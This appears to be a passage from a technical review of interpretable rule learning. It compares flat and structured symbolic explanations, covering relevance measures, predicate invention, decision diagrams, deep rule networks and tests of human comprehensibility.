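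The original measure has the same difficulty with separate concepts. Splitting a concept into smaller ones can never lower its relevance because, as in the proof, the part that keeps the highest label scores at least as high as the old concept. Without the ban on mere renaming, a rule that gave each of its conditions a new symbol would always rank at least as high as any other grouping. For the trains, such a rule would score {[2,2], [1,1]}, the same as the clean grouping.

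The increase in relevance comes from scoring structured and flat rules differently, not from the grouping itself. For a structured rule, the method keeps the intervals of the items in the main line separate, but for a flat rule it merges them into one. The journal version calls this distinction deliberate.

If the method instead kept the intervals apart in both cases, the flat train rule would also score {[2,2], [1,1]} and tie with the clean grouping. The four groupings that previously tied with the flat rule would rank below it. With the same scoring for both, grouping could never raise any rule's relevance, only lower it or leave it unchanged, because the feature with the highest label in each concept has an interval that matches or beats the concept's own.

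It may make sense to score flat lines and structured rules differently, perhaps because people take in a flat line as a single mixture and a structured rule one concept at a time. But Remark 36 can't support this claim about readers, because the definitions already assume it.

### Equal rank does not mean related

King wanted terms that were relevant and belonged together. The labels record relevance directly, but they give only indirect evidence of whether terms belong together, since two equally important terms may have little to do with each other.

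The wheels and the load of a train both have label 1, for instance, but the number of wheels has no obvious connection to the shape of the load. In the mutagen ranking, hydrophobicity (the tendency to repel water) shares a label with LUMO (a measure of electron energy). A concept that combined the two would have the narrowest possible interval, but a chemist might still struggle to name it.

Terms with different labels can also belong together. A chemist might want one concept for a ring structure and the test result it tends to produce, but the measure would treat the combination as a mixture. King's comment about inadequate vocabulary is consistent with this. If a program keeps combining the same two unlike terms, the combination may be a useful concept that has no name yet.

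Srinivasan and colleagues report that their discussions with the expert suggested certain combinations of terms may be more relevant than others, and some may be definitely irrelevant. They planned to use this information when generating features. Labels on single terms can't express it unless someone adds the combination to the background knowledge, as with the short closed car.

The journal version also suggests that a program might estimate a feature's relevance from data instead of using an expert's ranking, for example by counting how often the feature occurs in explanations. Srinivasan and colleagues do not pursue this. It would change what the measure means, because a coincidence could look relevant if the model relied on it heavily.

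### The carcinogen example

The compound from the first section shows these problems in a real explanation. The 2018 paper identifies the flat rule's five conditions by number:

| Feature | Content | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| F537 | a hydrogen atom of a certain type, with a numerical threshold | [1,1] |
| F1196 | carbon atoms of a certain type, with a numerical threshold | [1,1] |
| F610 | a type of six-membered ring, and a positive Ames test | [2,4] |
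| F611 | a negative salmonella test and a positive mouse lymphoma test | [4,4] |
| F1657 | a combination of three genetic test results | [4,4] |

The flat rule links atoms to genetic tests, so its relevance is {[1,4]}. The paper gives three structured versions of the rule. One separates F1657 from the other four conditions, one separates F611, and one groups F611 and F1657 and leaves the other three. All three have relevance {[1,4], [4,4]}, which ranks above {[1,4]}.

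In each version, one concept contains only test results and the other is still as mixed as the flat rule. The second concept has three or four of the five conditions, including atom-level features and the ring. An auditor who found the flat rule hard to follow would still have to read most of it.

A tidier split would put the two atom-level features in one concept and the three features that involve test results in the other. Its relevance, {[1,1], [2,4]}, is better than the flat rule's but worse than that of the three printed versions, because [2,4] is lower than [4,4]. The measure therefore ranks a rule with one excellent concept and one that thoroughly mixes atoms and tests above a rule that keeps them apart.

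The five conditions can be split into two groups in 15 ways, and only the three printed versions reach the top score. Four others, including the tidier split, score lower but still above the flat rule. The remaining eight put the two atom-level features in different concepts and score the same as the flat rule.

A split into three concepts could separate the atoms, the ring feature and the pure test results. Its relevance would be {[1,1], [2,4], [4,4]}, which ties with the printed versions. Srinivasan and colleagues considered only splits into two, to minimize the number of new concepts.

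In the journal version, the program builds the first of its two concepts by starting with the feature of highest relevance and adding others for as long as the concept still ranks above the flat rule. The remaining features go into the second concept. On the trains, this gives the clean grouping if the program takes the features in order of relevance. In that case, it starts with the short car, adds the closed car, and stops before the wheels, because adding them would lower the concept's interval to [1,2].

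The search procedure produces the tidy groupings, since the measure ranks lopsided ones just as high. On the carcinogen rule, the same procedure would start with F611 and F1657, then add F610 because [2,4] is still better than [1,4]. It would stop at the atoms and return the tidier split. Yet the journal version still prints the three higher-scoring versions, so either the program did something else or the description is incomplete. The search procedure may matter more than the theorem to someone reading the explanation.

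### How often relevance changed the explanation

Relevance only breaks ties between equally faithful rules, so it can change the result by replacing a flat rule with either another flat rule or a structured one.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured how often relevance affected the choice in the smaller neighbourhoods. For both neighbourhood sizes, they also counted how often the final explanation was structured:

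| Problem | Labels | Relevance affected the choice (5 places) | Explanation was structured (5 / 10 places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagens | 5 | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Carcinogens | 4 | 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.36 |
| DssTox | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Amine | 2 | 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Choline | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Scop | 2 | 0.27 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Toxic | 2 | 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Relevance often mattered, but grouping rarely did. In the smaller neighbourhoods, relevance affected about four in five mutagen explanations, yet almost none of the final explanations were structured. For the carcinogens, at least 75 of the 77 percentage points must come from choices between flat rules. These figures are good evidence that an expert's ranking can break ties, but they provide very little evidence about structure.

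Rule length explains much of this, since few rules in the smaller neighbourhoods had enough conditions to group. Srinivasan and colleagues also attribute the higher figure for carcinogens in larger neighbourhoods to longer explanations.

They conjecture that relevance is more likely to affect the choice when the ranking has a wider range. The averages are consistent with this, at 0 for the problem with one label, 0.29 for the four with two labels, and 0.80 for the mutagens and carcinogens. But the four Alzheimer's problems are closely related, so the averages compare only a few kinds of data. The text also gives four labels for both the mutagens and the carcinogens, while the appendix lists five for the mutagens.

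Even with a wide range, grouping helps only if some feature avoids the lowest label. This may be why none of the Alzheimer's explanations were structured, even though the rules for Choline and Toxic averaged about three conditions in the larger neighbourhoods. The higher-ranked Alzheimer's terms describe properties such as the size and polarity of a substituent, a chemical group attached to the drug's basic template. A feature that uses such a property probably has to include the substitution too, which has label 1. Every interval would then start at 1, so grouping could not raise relevance.

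### What breaking ties by relevance can conceal

The number of tied rules can be very large. For example, the carcinogen compound with 397 active features might have three neighbours, all of which the network puts in the same class as the compound. Each neighbour can lack at most five of the compound's features, so all four compounds share at least 382 features. Each of these features alone gives a rule with perfect fidelity.

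The search keeps only five of these rules, even though those five are no better than the others on fidelity. Selecting among them by relevance then yields the rule an expert would find most credible. If the five include one rule about a genetic test result and another about a detail of a hydrogen atom, the explanation will cite the test, regardless of which one the network used.

Preferring terms that experts consider relevant makes sense for a scientist looking for a plausible hypothesis. An auditor has the opposite interest, because a model's fault may lie in a term that no expert would consider relevant. Suppose a network classes trains by their wheels, and all the nearby trains with three-wheeled cars also have short cars. "Has a short car" and "has a three-wheeled car" are then equally faithful, and the ranking selects the short car. The auditor sees a reasonable rule but not the network's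 dependence on wheels.

An auditor could guard against this by asking for all the tied rules, or at least the one with the lowest relevance. The method already has to compare several equally faithful rules, so showing more than one would take little extra work.

### From ranking terms to exchanging explanations

Srinivasan and colleagues present relevance as a first attempt to make readable explanations comprehensible, but even in the journal version they leave testing comprehension to later work. In both versions of the paper, they mention that the domain expert correctly identified the class of the carcinogen example after seeing the symbolic explanation. This observation covers only one compound and does not compare the flat and structured explanations.

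In later work, Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues built networks of composed features, where the structure comes from the network instead of from regrouping a finished rule. Two operations are enough to build every complex feature in their language from simple ones, including "has a car that is both short and closed". They used the networks to explain another model's predictions on ten real data sets.

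*Relevance* in the 2018 sense describes an explanation before anyone has read it. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) instead studies how two parties exchange predictions and explanations. It models a person and a machine-learning system as automata, simple abstract machines that send each other messages under a fixed protocol, and defines intelligibility by the sequence of messages. Intelligibility can be one-way or two-way, so the machine may also have to use the person's explanations.

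*Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) applies the protocol to exchanges between a human expert and a language model. Each message has a tag recording the sender's response. The strictest grade, "ultra-strong" intelligibility, requires at least one message tagged as a revision.

This is closer to a test of understanding, because an explanation must affect whoever receives it. But a revision doesn't prove that the recipient understood, since people also change their answers out of deference. The 2023 paper therefore sets out extra conditions under which the message tags would match intelligibility in the ordinary sense. Neither definition depends on whether an explanation is flat or structured, so the protocol could in principle compare the two forms by presenting both and recording the responses.

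## Where do intermediate concepts come from, and when do they shorten a rule set?

Intermediate concepts shorten a rule set only when several rules share them or when a concept has several alternative definitions. Using them just to group the conditions of a single rule makes it longer. An expert can supply the concepts, or a program can look for them in the rules or the data. Programs can find compact structures, at least on small problems, but readers often can't tell what the concepts mean, and few researchers have checked whether readers understand them.

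### When a concept saves space

The flat train rule is one rule with four conditions. The structured version has three rules with six conditions, because the main rule contains A and B, and their definitions contain the original four. In general, splitting n conditions into k groups gives k + 1 rules with n + k conditions. In the structured explanations that Srinivasan and colleagues construct, each concept occurs only once in the main rule, so every structured explanation is longer than its flat counterpart.

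A concept can save space when more than one rule uses it. Suppose the same m conditions occur together in u rules:

```
written out each time:   m × u conditions
defined once:            m + u conditions
saving:                  (m − 1) × (u − 1) − 1
```

If the same three conditions are used in two places, writing them out each time takes six conditions. Defining them once as a concept takes five, because the definition has three conditions and the concept's name then appears twice. Two conditions used twice take four either way, while three conditions used ten times take 30 written out and 13 with a concept. Counting the concept's name at the start of its definition adds one to each total with a concept, which makes three conditions used twice a tie.

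Intermediate concepts shorten a rule set much more when they have alternative definitions. Suppose a train is eastbound if A, B and C hold, and there are three ways to satisfy each concept. The structured version needs one main rule and nine definitions, or ten rules in all. A flat version needs a rule for every combination of alternatives, which is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If each alternative has two conditions, the structured version has 21 conditions and the flat one has 162. A fourth concept of the same kind would add three rules to the structured version and triple the number of flat rules.

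The 2018 definition of a structured explanation excludes this saving because it allows each concept only one definition. That restriction makes sense when one rule explains one prediction, but it means the strongest argument from length applies to rule sets that describe many cases.

### The parity example

Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, illustrate the saving with parity, the question of whether an even or odd number of features is true. Take five features, f1 to f5, and a rule set that should apply when an even number of them are true. With the concepts renamed, their structured version is

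```
even45    ← f4, f5
even45    ← not f4, not f5
even345   ← f3, not even45
even345   ← not f3, even45
even2345  ← f2, not even345
even2345  ← not f2, even345
even      ← f1, not even2345
even      ← not f1, even2345
```

The first concept holds when f4 and f5 are both true or both false. Each later concept adds one feature. For example, if f3 is true, the number of true features among f3, f4 and f5 is even only if the number among f4 and f5 is odd.

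These eight rules have 16 conditions. The shortest flat version has 16 rules with five conditions each, or 80 conditions. Changing any single feature changes the answer, so a rule that left out a feature would cover both an even and an odd case. Every flat rule must therefore mention all five features, so it can cover only one of the 32 possible cases. Sixteen of those cases are even, and each needs its own rule.

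For r features, the flat version needs 2^(r−1) rules and the structured version needs 2(r − 1). That is 512 rules versus 18 for ten features, and 524,288 versus 38 for twenty.

Parity is an extreme case. Beck and Fürnkranz also give a randomly generated rule set with nine flat rules and 24 conditions. Defining two concepts, each with three alternatives, reduces it to eight rules and 14 conditions, which is over 40% fewer conditions but only one fewer rule.

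A shorter rule set can still give a longer explanation of a single case. In the seminar slides *Towards Deep and Interpretable Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz asks why a particular case belongs to the parity class. One flat rule answers this completely, however many other rules there are. With the structured version, the reader has to understand every concept that leads to the answer. Fürnkranz concludes that structure helps only if all the concepts are easy to interpret.

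### Concepts from an expert

According to Lavrac (1994), a learning program can construct new terms, or an expert can propose them. In Alen Shapiro's *Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1987), an expert proposed the concepts and a program defined them. Programs could already learn decision trees for chess endgames, but chess players struggled to follow the larger ones.

In one of Shapiro's endgames, White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. The expert divides the main question, whether White can win, into smaller questions, such as whether Black can delay the promotion. The expert keeps dividing these until they can be answered from simple properties of the position. For each question, the expert lists the relevant properties and supplies example positions with their answers, and a program learns a small decision tree from the examples. The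 answers to the lower questions are inputs to the trees above them.

The concepts make sense to at least the expert, who chose and named them before the program learned anything. The expert can also check each small tree separately. But the definitions come from examples, so a tree may not match its name in positions the examples did not cover. Another chess player may also understand the name differently. The main drawback is the time the expert must spend, and the method does not help with problems that no expert knows how to divide.

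### Factoring out repeated conditions

*Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction* (Muggleton, 1987) describes a program, Duce, that proposes concepts. A person, the "oracle", accepts or rejects them and supplies names. Duce starts with flat rules, which may be as specific as the examples themselves, and looks for the change that would shorten them most.

Two of its operations create concepts. Inter-construction takes conditions that appear in rules for different conclusions and gives them a shared definition. Intra-construction takes two rules for the same conclusion and turns the parts that differ into alternative definitions:

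```
Inter-construction
  before:  p ← a, b, c, d        after:  p ← new, d
           q ← a, b, c, e                q ← new, e

new ← a, b, c

Intra-construction
  before:  p ← a, b, c, d        after:  p ← a, b, new
           p ← a, b, e, f                new ← c, d

new ← e, f
```

Here, each operation adds a rule but reduces the number of conditions from eight to seven. Neither changes which cases satisfy p or q. Some of Duce's other operations generalise the rules, for example by dropping conditions. These can change the answers, which is another reason they need the oracle's approval. An auditor who wants to restructure an explanation without affecting its fidelity would have to avoid those operations.

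Muggleton tried Duce on Shapiro's pawn endgame and compared the result with the existing hand-built structure. The chess expert Ivan Bratko found the new concepts meaningful. Most later methods lack such a check by a subject expert. However, this was only one expert's opinion, and Duce lets an oracle reject concepts that make no sense, which makes a good result more likely. Muggleton also applied Duce to a diagnostic expert system.

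### Splitting the target from the top

HINT, which Blaž Zupan and colleagues described in *Learning by Discovering Concept Hierarchies* (1999), works on a table of examples instead of a set of rules. It adapts a technique for designing switching circuits. The program searches for a group of features that affects the answer only through one new concept.

To test a group, the program arranges the examples in a grid. Each column stands for one combination of values of the features in the group, and each row for one combination of the remaining features. The grid for the parity of f3, f4 and f5, with f4 and f5 as the group, is as follows:

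| | f4 no, f5 no | f4 no, f5 yes | f4 yes, f5 no | f4 yes, f5 yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **f3 no** | even | odd | odd | even |
| **f3 yes** | odd | even | even | odd |

The two outer columns are identical, and so are the two inner columns, so the answer never depends on which combination within a pair occurs. The program can therefore replace f4 and f5 with a single two-valued concept, which is even45. It tries different groups, selects those that give the simplest concepts, and repeats the process on the new concept's definition and on what remains of the target.

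Real data rarely fill the whole grid. HINT merges two columns if they agree wherever both have entries, so sparse data make accidental merges more likely. The resulting rules may match every example even if the new concept doesn't correspond to anything real.

HINT doesn't name the concepts it creates. Zupan and colleagues tested whether its hierarchies were meaningful, in one way by using data from decision models that experts had built by hand and comparing the concepts HINT recovered with the experts' own. They reported good results. This shows that HINT can recover a sensible structure that already exists, but many data sets have no such hierarchy to compare against.

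### Inventing predicates during a proof

Meta-interpretive learning finds concepts while it tries to prove that the examples follow from known facts. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad described the method in a 2015 paper on predicate invention. The user supplies templates, called metarules, that fix the shape of the rules but leave their relations open. One template might be "P holds between x and y if Q holds between x and z, and R holds between z and y".

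In the "grandparent" example from the first section, the program arrives at the invented relation `inv` as follows:

1. It takes an example, such as Ann being Carl's grandparent, and chooses a template whose conclusion can match it.
2. It fills the open places with known relations or with the new symbol `inv`.
3. If it has used `inv`, it tries to prove the `inv` conditions too, adding definitions from the templates where necessary.
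4. It carries the rules over to the next example and backtracks if they fail or cover a negative example.
5. It looks for programs with few rules first and allows more rules only when the shorter programs fail.

Without a new concept, grandparent needs four rules: mother's mother, mother's father, father's mother and father's father. With `inv`, it needs three:

```
grandparent(x, y) ← inv(x, z), inv(z, y)
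inv(x, y) ← mother(x, y)
inv(x, y) ← father(x, y)
```

The program finds this version first because it is shorter. The preference for short programs produces a familiar concept here because both steps of the relation use that concept, and it can be satisfied in two ways. For great-grandparent, the flat version would need eight rules, while the structured version would still need only three if the templates allowed a rule with three conditions.

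Recursion can shorten a rule set even more. The rule "x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of y" uses the concept it defines. Together with the rule that a parent is an ancestor, it covers any number of generations. A flat rule set would need a separate rule for each generation, so no finite one could cover them all.

The user still has a lot of influence, since the program can't invent a concept that doesn't fit the templates. Someone else also has to name the concepts it invents. Researchers have since tested invented predicates of this kind on people, but Fürnkranz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none of the work they reviewed on inventing predicates, from Duce to the 2015 paper, had systematically evaluated how interpretable the resulting structures were. They also knew of no program that could learn deeply structured rules for realistic problems.

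### Merging branches of a decision diagram

Another approach is to learn flat rules with an existing program and compress them afterwards. Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2021) do this in *Structuring Rule Sets Using Binary Decision Diagrams* with a method from circuit design, where engineers look for the smallest representation of a logical function.

A binary decision diagram tests one feature at a time, with one branch for yes and another for no. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) gives the standard conditions for a reduced, ordered diagram. Every path must test the features in the same order, no test may have both branches leading to the same place, and no two parts of the diagram may be identical.

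A full decision tree for the parity of five features contains 31 tests: one of f1, two of f2, and so on up to 16 of f5. The reduced diagram contains only nine. After the first test, only whether the number of true features so far is even or odd matters, so each later feature appears at just two nodes. The part of the diagram below such a node checks whether the remaining features have the right parity. Several paths can lead to the same check, which makes it a natural intermediate concept.

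Beck and colleagues convert the flat rules into an equivalent diagram and extract a new rule set that includes intermediate concepts. The method reliably detected concepts and compressed the rules on small artificial data sets, but on a simple real data set they found the resulting structures too complex to interpret. The diagram gives the same answers as the flat rules, so the problem lay in the concepts.

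One reason may be that the diagram tests features in a fixed order. The order that produces the smallest diagram need not put related features together, and a concept defined as "whatever remains to be checked at this point" may have no natural description. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* notes that ordinary decision trees can test features in a different order on each branch. This may make the sequences of decisions shorter and possibly easier to understand, even if the tree as a whole contains repetition.

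### Training several layers of rules

A program that learns concepts along with the rules has no examples of the concepts. The training data record which trains are eastbound, but not which trains satisfy A. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues identify two requirements in *Learning Structured Declarative Rule Sets* (2020). Later rules must be able to use the conclusions of earlier ones, and the program needs a way to evaluate a rule whose conclusion does not appear in the data.

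They describe an attempt to train rules layer by layer, with each layer using the predictions of the one before. Every layer was trained to predict the target directly, which prevented the program from discovering complex concepts. In the parity problem, for example, knowing whether f4 and f5 match doesn't help predict the parity of all five features, which is still even in half the cases. A program that scores each rule by how well it predicts the target would discard even45, although the short solution depends on it.

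Beck and Fürnkranz instead trained all the layers together. Their networks alternate layers of "and" with layers of "or", and each connection is either on or off, so the network can be read as rules. Training starts with random connections. For each batch of 50 examples in the artificial data, the program tries switching each connection and keeps the switch that most improves the accuracy of the final answer. It repeats this until no switch helps, then moves to the next batch. After five passes through the data, it makes a final round of changes on the full training set.

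They compared three networks trained in this way. The shallow network had one hidden layer with room for 20 flat rules. The deeper networks had three hidden layers, with 32, 8 and 2 nodes, or five, with 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. They also ran two established programs, the rule learner RIPPER and the decision-tree learner CART. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Data | Five layers | Three layers | One layer | RIPPER | CART |
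|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artificial sets, average | 94.7 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| Car evaluation | 90.0 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| Connect-4 | 77.3 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| Chess endgame | 96.7 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| Monk-1 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 89.4 |
| Monk-2 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 68.7 | 78.7 |
| Monk-3 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| Mushroom | 100 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100 |
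| Tic-tac-toe | 89.6 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Congressional votes | 96.6 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |

On the artificial data, each deep network beat the shallow one on 15 of the 20 sets. The advantage was small, about one percentage point on average, but statistically significant at the 95% level for three layers and the 90% level for five. Beck and Fürnkranz made sure that 20 flat rules were enough to represent each target, although they generated the data with random five-layer networks, which might seem to favour depth. They had used 15 of the 20 sets to choose the settings for all three networks.

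On the real data, depth seems to help when the target has a structure to find. The largest gain over the shallow network was on car evaluation, whose labels come from a decision model that experts built with intermediate concepts such as price and comfort. In tic-tac-toe, the target is whether one player has three in a row. Eight flat rules describe it exactly, and the shallow network did best of the three networks. It also did slightly better on the data from Shapiro's chess pawn endgame, so concepts that help an expert organise a problem don't necessarily help this kind of program learn it.

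RIPPER and CART both averaged higher than the networks on the artificial data and did much better on car evaluation. Both took less than a second per artificial set, while the deep networks took up to three minutes. Beck and Fürnkranz think RIPPER and CART clearly did better on the real data too. Their figures support this for CART, but the five-layer network beat RIPPER on six of the nine sets.

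Beck and Fürnkranz inspected some of the learned rules themselves. After simplifying the three-layer network for one artificial dataset by hand, they found that it did not use its last two layers. It was a flat rule set in a form that made this hard to see. The five-layer network did use its depth, but some of it was wasted. For example, it combined a pair of conditions with other rules in one layer, then recovered the original pair in a later one. They concluded that useful structures emerge but are not easily interpretable, though they did not test the rules on any other readers.

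A later program, CORD, returned to learning one layer at a time, but with a stronger rule learner called LORD. LORD looks for the best flat rule for each training example, so it can produce huge rule sets. Fürnkranz reports one with 1.6 million rules for a large data set. CORD combines layers of "and" and "or" rules, and in most cases it was more accurate than learners restricted to one kind. Adding more layers brought modest and inconsistent improvements. Fürnkranz sees reasons to expect deep rules to outperform shallow ones in some cases, but no convincing evidence yet. He lists as an open question whether structured rule sets are more interpretable.

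### Structured rules in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems avoid inventing concepts. *RLIE* (2025), for example, uses language models to interpret each rule and judge whether it applies to a case, then combines these judgments with a logistic regression that gives each rule a weight. The rules remain flat, and the only structure is the weighted sum of the judgments.

Writing the way rules are combined as pure logic can require intermediate concepts, even when they make the rule set longer. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues give an example with three weighted rules and a default. To express majority voting without weights, they add a concept for each rule that records whether it applies, which gives nine rules instead of four. Treating the same rules as an ordered list, in which the first rule that applies decides, takes seven. These concepts make the procedure explicit, but they mean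 things like "rule 1 applies" and don't describe the subject matter.

*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) trains a network with several layers but multiplies their weights together to extract the rules. Every rule then leads directly to the target, so the intermediate layers help with learning but do not appear in the explanation.

*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) keeps the intermediate layers. It extracts rules that describe when a hidden node's activation lies above or below a threshold, based on the nodes in another layer. The program names each concept after its layer, node, comparison and threshold, as in "node 0 of hidden layer 2 is at most −0.37244028". These concepts refer to something the network computes, whereas a folded concept need not correspond to anything inside the network. The name identifies the node, but a reader can't tell from it what the node's activation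 means.

The most readable concepts still come from people. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a program that, like a concept bottleneck model, starts with a list of concepts that people have already named. It learns rules that define some of these concepts in terms of others. It also learns a priority for each concept and excludes any rule that would break the resulting order, so no concept can depend on itself, even indirectly.

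## By what criteria are structured and flat rule sets compared?

Researchers mostly compare rule sets by counting rules and conditions, and these counts can favour either the structured or the flat form of the same explanation. Tests with people come closer to measuring understanding, but they usually measure how well a reader can apply a rule, and an auditor also has to notice when a rule is bad.

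### Counting rules, conditions and symbols

The simplest measures are the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule and the total number of conditions. Structured rule sets also have a depth, which is the length of the longest chain of concepts between the main rule and the original features. The flat train rule has depth 0, its structured version has depth 1, and the structured parity rules in the previous section have depth 3.

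Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues define a finer count, textual complexity, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. It counts how often predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in the text. Predicate symbols are the names of features, concepts and conclusions, and variables such as x stand for cases. Function symbols build compound terms, and the examples here have none. The flat train rule contains five predicate symbols, each with one variable, so its textual complexity is 10. The structured version contains nine predicate symbols and nine variables, so its textual complexity is 18.

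| | Train, flat | Train, structured | Grandparent, flat | Grandparent, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total conditions | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Textual complexity | 10 | 18 | 36 | 21 |

For the trains, structure shortens the longest rule but increases every other count, so the choice of count can decide which version is acceptable. In *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, Chiu (2025) limits both the length of each rule and the total length of all rules, and calls these limits "interpretability constraints". Chiu's rule sets are flat, but the same limits could apply to the trains. Allowing at most three conditions per rule would exclude the flat version, while allowing at most five in total would exclude the structured one.

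The two criteria from the 2018 paper are fidelity, which is the same for the structured and flat versions, and relevance, which is higher for the structured one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not measure whether anyone understood either version better, so these criteria don't establish which is easier to audit.

### What the counts leave out

Replacing the invented name `inv` with "parent" makes the grandparent rules much easier to read, but their textual complexity is still 21. According to Muggleton and colleagues, earlier work on expert systems associated comprehension with small structures, but also with coherent ones and with combinations of familiar concepts. Textual complexity measures only size, so Muggleton and colleagues treat the link between low textual complexity and understanding as a hypothesis to test. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's remark from 2000 that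 no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

Totals also don't show how much of a rule set a reader needs for one case. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures the complexity of a single prediction by the length of the rule that produces it, so the longest rule sets the upper limit. This works for flat rules, but to follow a structured rule, a reader also needs the rules that define its terms. If none of the five parity features is true, the reader needs one rule with five conditions in the flat version, but four rules with eight conditions in the structured version.

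Rules can also depend on each other in ways that their text doesn't show. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) gives an example about flight delays. One rule assigns a 72% chance of delay to flights in winter snow, and another assigns 35% to evening flights from large hubs. If the rules are checked in that order and the first match decides the prediction, the second rule covers only evening flights from large hubs that are not in winter snow. A reader who sees only its two printed conditions will wrongly apply it to flights in winter snow as well.

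Finally, good organisation can make a large model easier to inspect without making it small. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) describes models with about a thousand or more rules, divided among 45 to 703 submodels. Each submodel depends on one variable, so a person can plot and inspect it separately. But to understand the whole model, the person has to trace the interactions among many submodels. Another program in the same comparison needed only about 6 to 46 rules. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

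Prose explanations have the same problem. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), researchers shortened their explanations of security warnings after a first study, but developers at a later workshop still complained of too much text. The researchers concluded that conciseness depends on structure as well as length.

### Counts in current rule learners

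Despite these problems, researchers still use counts as a stand-in for understanding in new work. Yang and van Leeuwen's program learns rules that each apply whenever their printed conditions hold, so the rules have no hidden conditions like those in the flight example. To compare it with other programs, they add up the conditions in each model and call the total a "natural proxy for interpretability". They leave out any model whose accuracy score (the area under the ROC curve) is more than 0.1 below that of their own. Among the remaining models, theirs had the fewest conditions on 16 of 31 data sets. They also check whether the probability attached to each rule holds on new data, but this doesn't test whether a reader understands the rule.

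Yang and van Leeuwen's way of totalling conditions puts structured models at a disadvantage. They treat each path through a decision tree as a separate rule, so a test near the top counts once for every path below it. The full tree for the parity of five features therefore has 160 conditions, although it contains only 31 tests. They acknowledge that shared tests make a tree compact to read as a diagram. Unfolding a structured rule set before counting its conditions would likewise remove the benefit of its shared concepts.

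Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, use parsimony and coverage as measures of interpretability. Coverage is the share of cases to which at least one rule applies. Their rule sets covered more than 2.5 times as many cases on average as those of the next best program. Higher coverage leaves fewer cases without an explanation, but a flat rule and its folded version apply to exactly the same cases, so coverage is no basis for choosing between them.

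### Testing readers after a brief study

Muggleton and colleagues model their test of understanding on the reading tests that schoolchildren take. A person studies a set of rules briefly, the experimenter takes the rules away, and the person classifies new cases. They define comprehensibility as the average accuracy of a given group of people on these cases. In one sample question, the rules define a relation `p` through another relation `p1`, which holds for fathers and mothers. The person learns that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, and has to say whether `p` holds between John and Harry.

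The score depends on which cases the experimenter chooses. The definition calls for a random sample, but if each of the four train features is true of half the trains, independently of the others, the rule covers only one train in 16, and someone who always answers "not eastbound" is right 94% of the time. The score also depends on memory, since readers answer without the rules in front of them, while most auditors can consult the explanation as they work.

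Three further measures accompany comprehensibility:

- Inspection time is the average time people spend studying the rules before they apply them.
- Recognition is the share of attempts in which people give a concept its correct public name. A name is public if everyone in the group already knows the concept, and private otherwise. For `p1`, the correct answer is "parent".
- Naming time is the average time people study the rules before they offer a name.

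Muggleton and colleagues propose inspection time and naming time as substitutes for scores that are harder to obtain. They expect people to spend longer inspecting rules they don't understand, and to take longer to choose names that turn out to be wrong. But people may also take longer because they are inspecting the rules carefully, and a reader who gives up early will record a short time.

Recognition can be measured only for concepts that have a public name among the readers. "Lactone ring" is a public name among chemists but not among the general public. The train concept A, which combines a short car with a closed car, has no established name in any group, so an experimenter could not score readers' answers. Flat rules have no intermediate concepts to recognise, but an experimenter could still compare the two forms by hiding the name of the conclusion and measuring how often readers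 of each grandparent program recognise "grandparent".

### Michie's criteria

In 1988, the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie set out three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues use as background to their tests. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach the result to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

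Flat and structured rule sets both meet the requirement that rules be expressed in symbols, however hard they are to read. Only the ultra-strong criterion involves a reader. Muggleton and colleagues test it by comparing people's accuracy after studying the examples with their accuracy after studying the program's rules.

This comparison shows whether people learn anything from a rule set, but not which form they learn most from. Suppose people classify 60% of new trains correctly after studying examples, 80% after reading the flat rule and 85% after reading the structured one. Both forms pass this test, so to choose between them, an experimenter has to compare the two groups of readers directly, with the same trains and the same study time.

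### Three tasks with the rule in view

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, test people while they can still see the explanation. Their three tasks, transferred to the trains, are as follows:

- **Simulation.** The reader gets the rule and a description of a train, and works out which class the rule assigns.
- **Verification.** The reader also gets a proposed class and decides whether it agrees with the rule.
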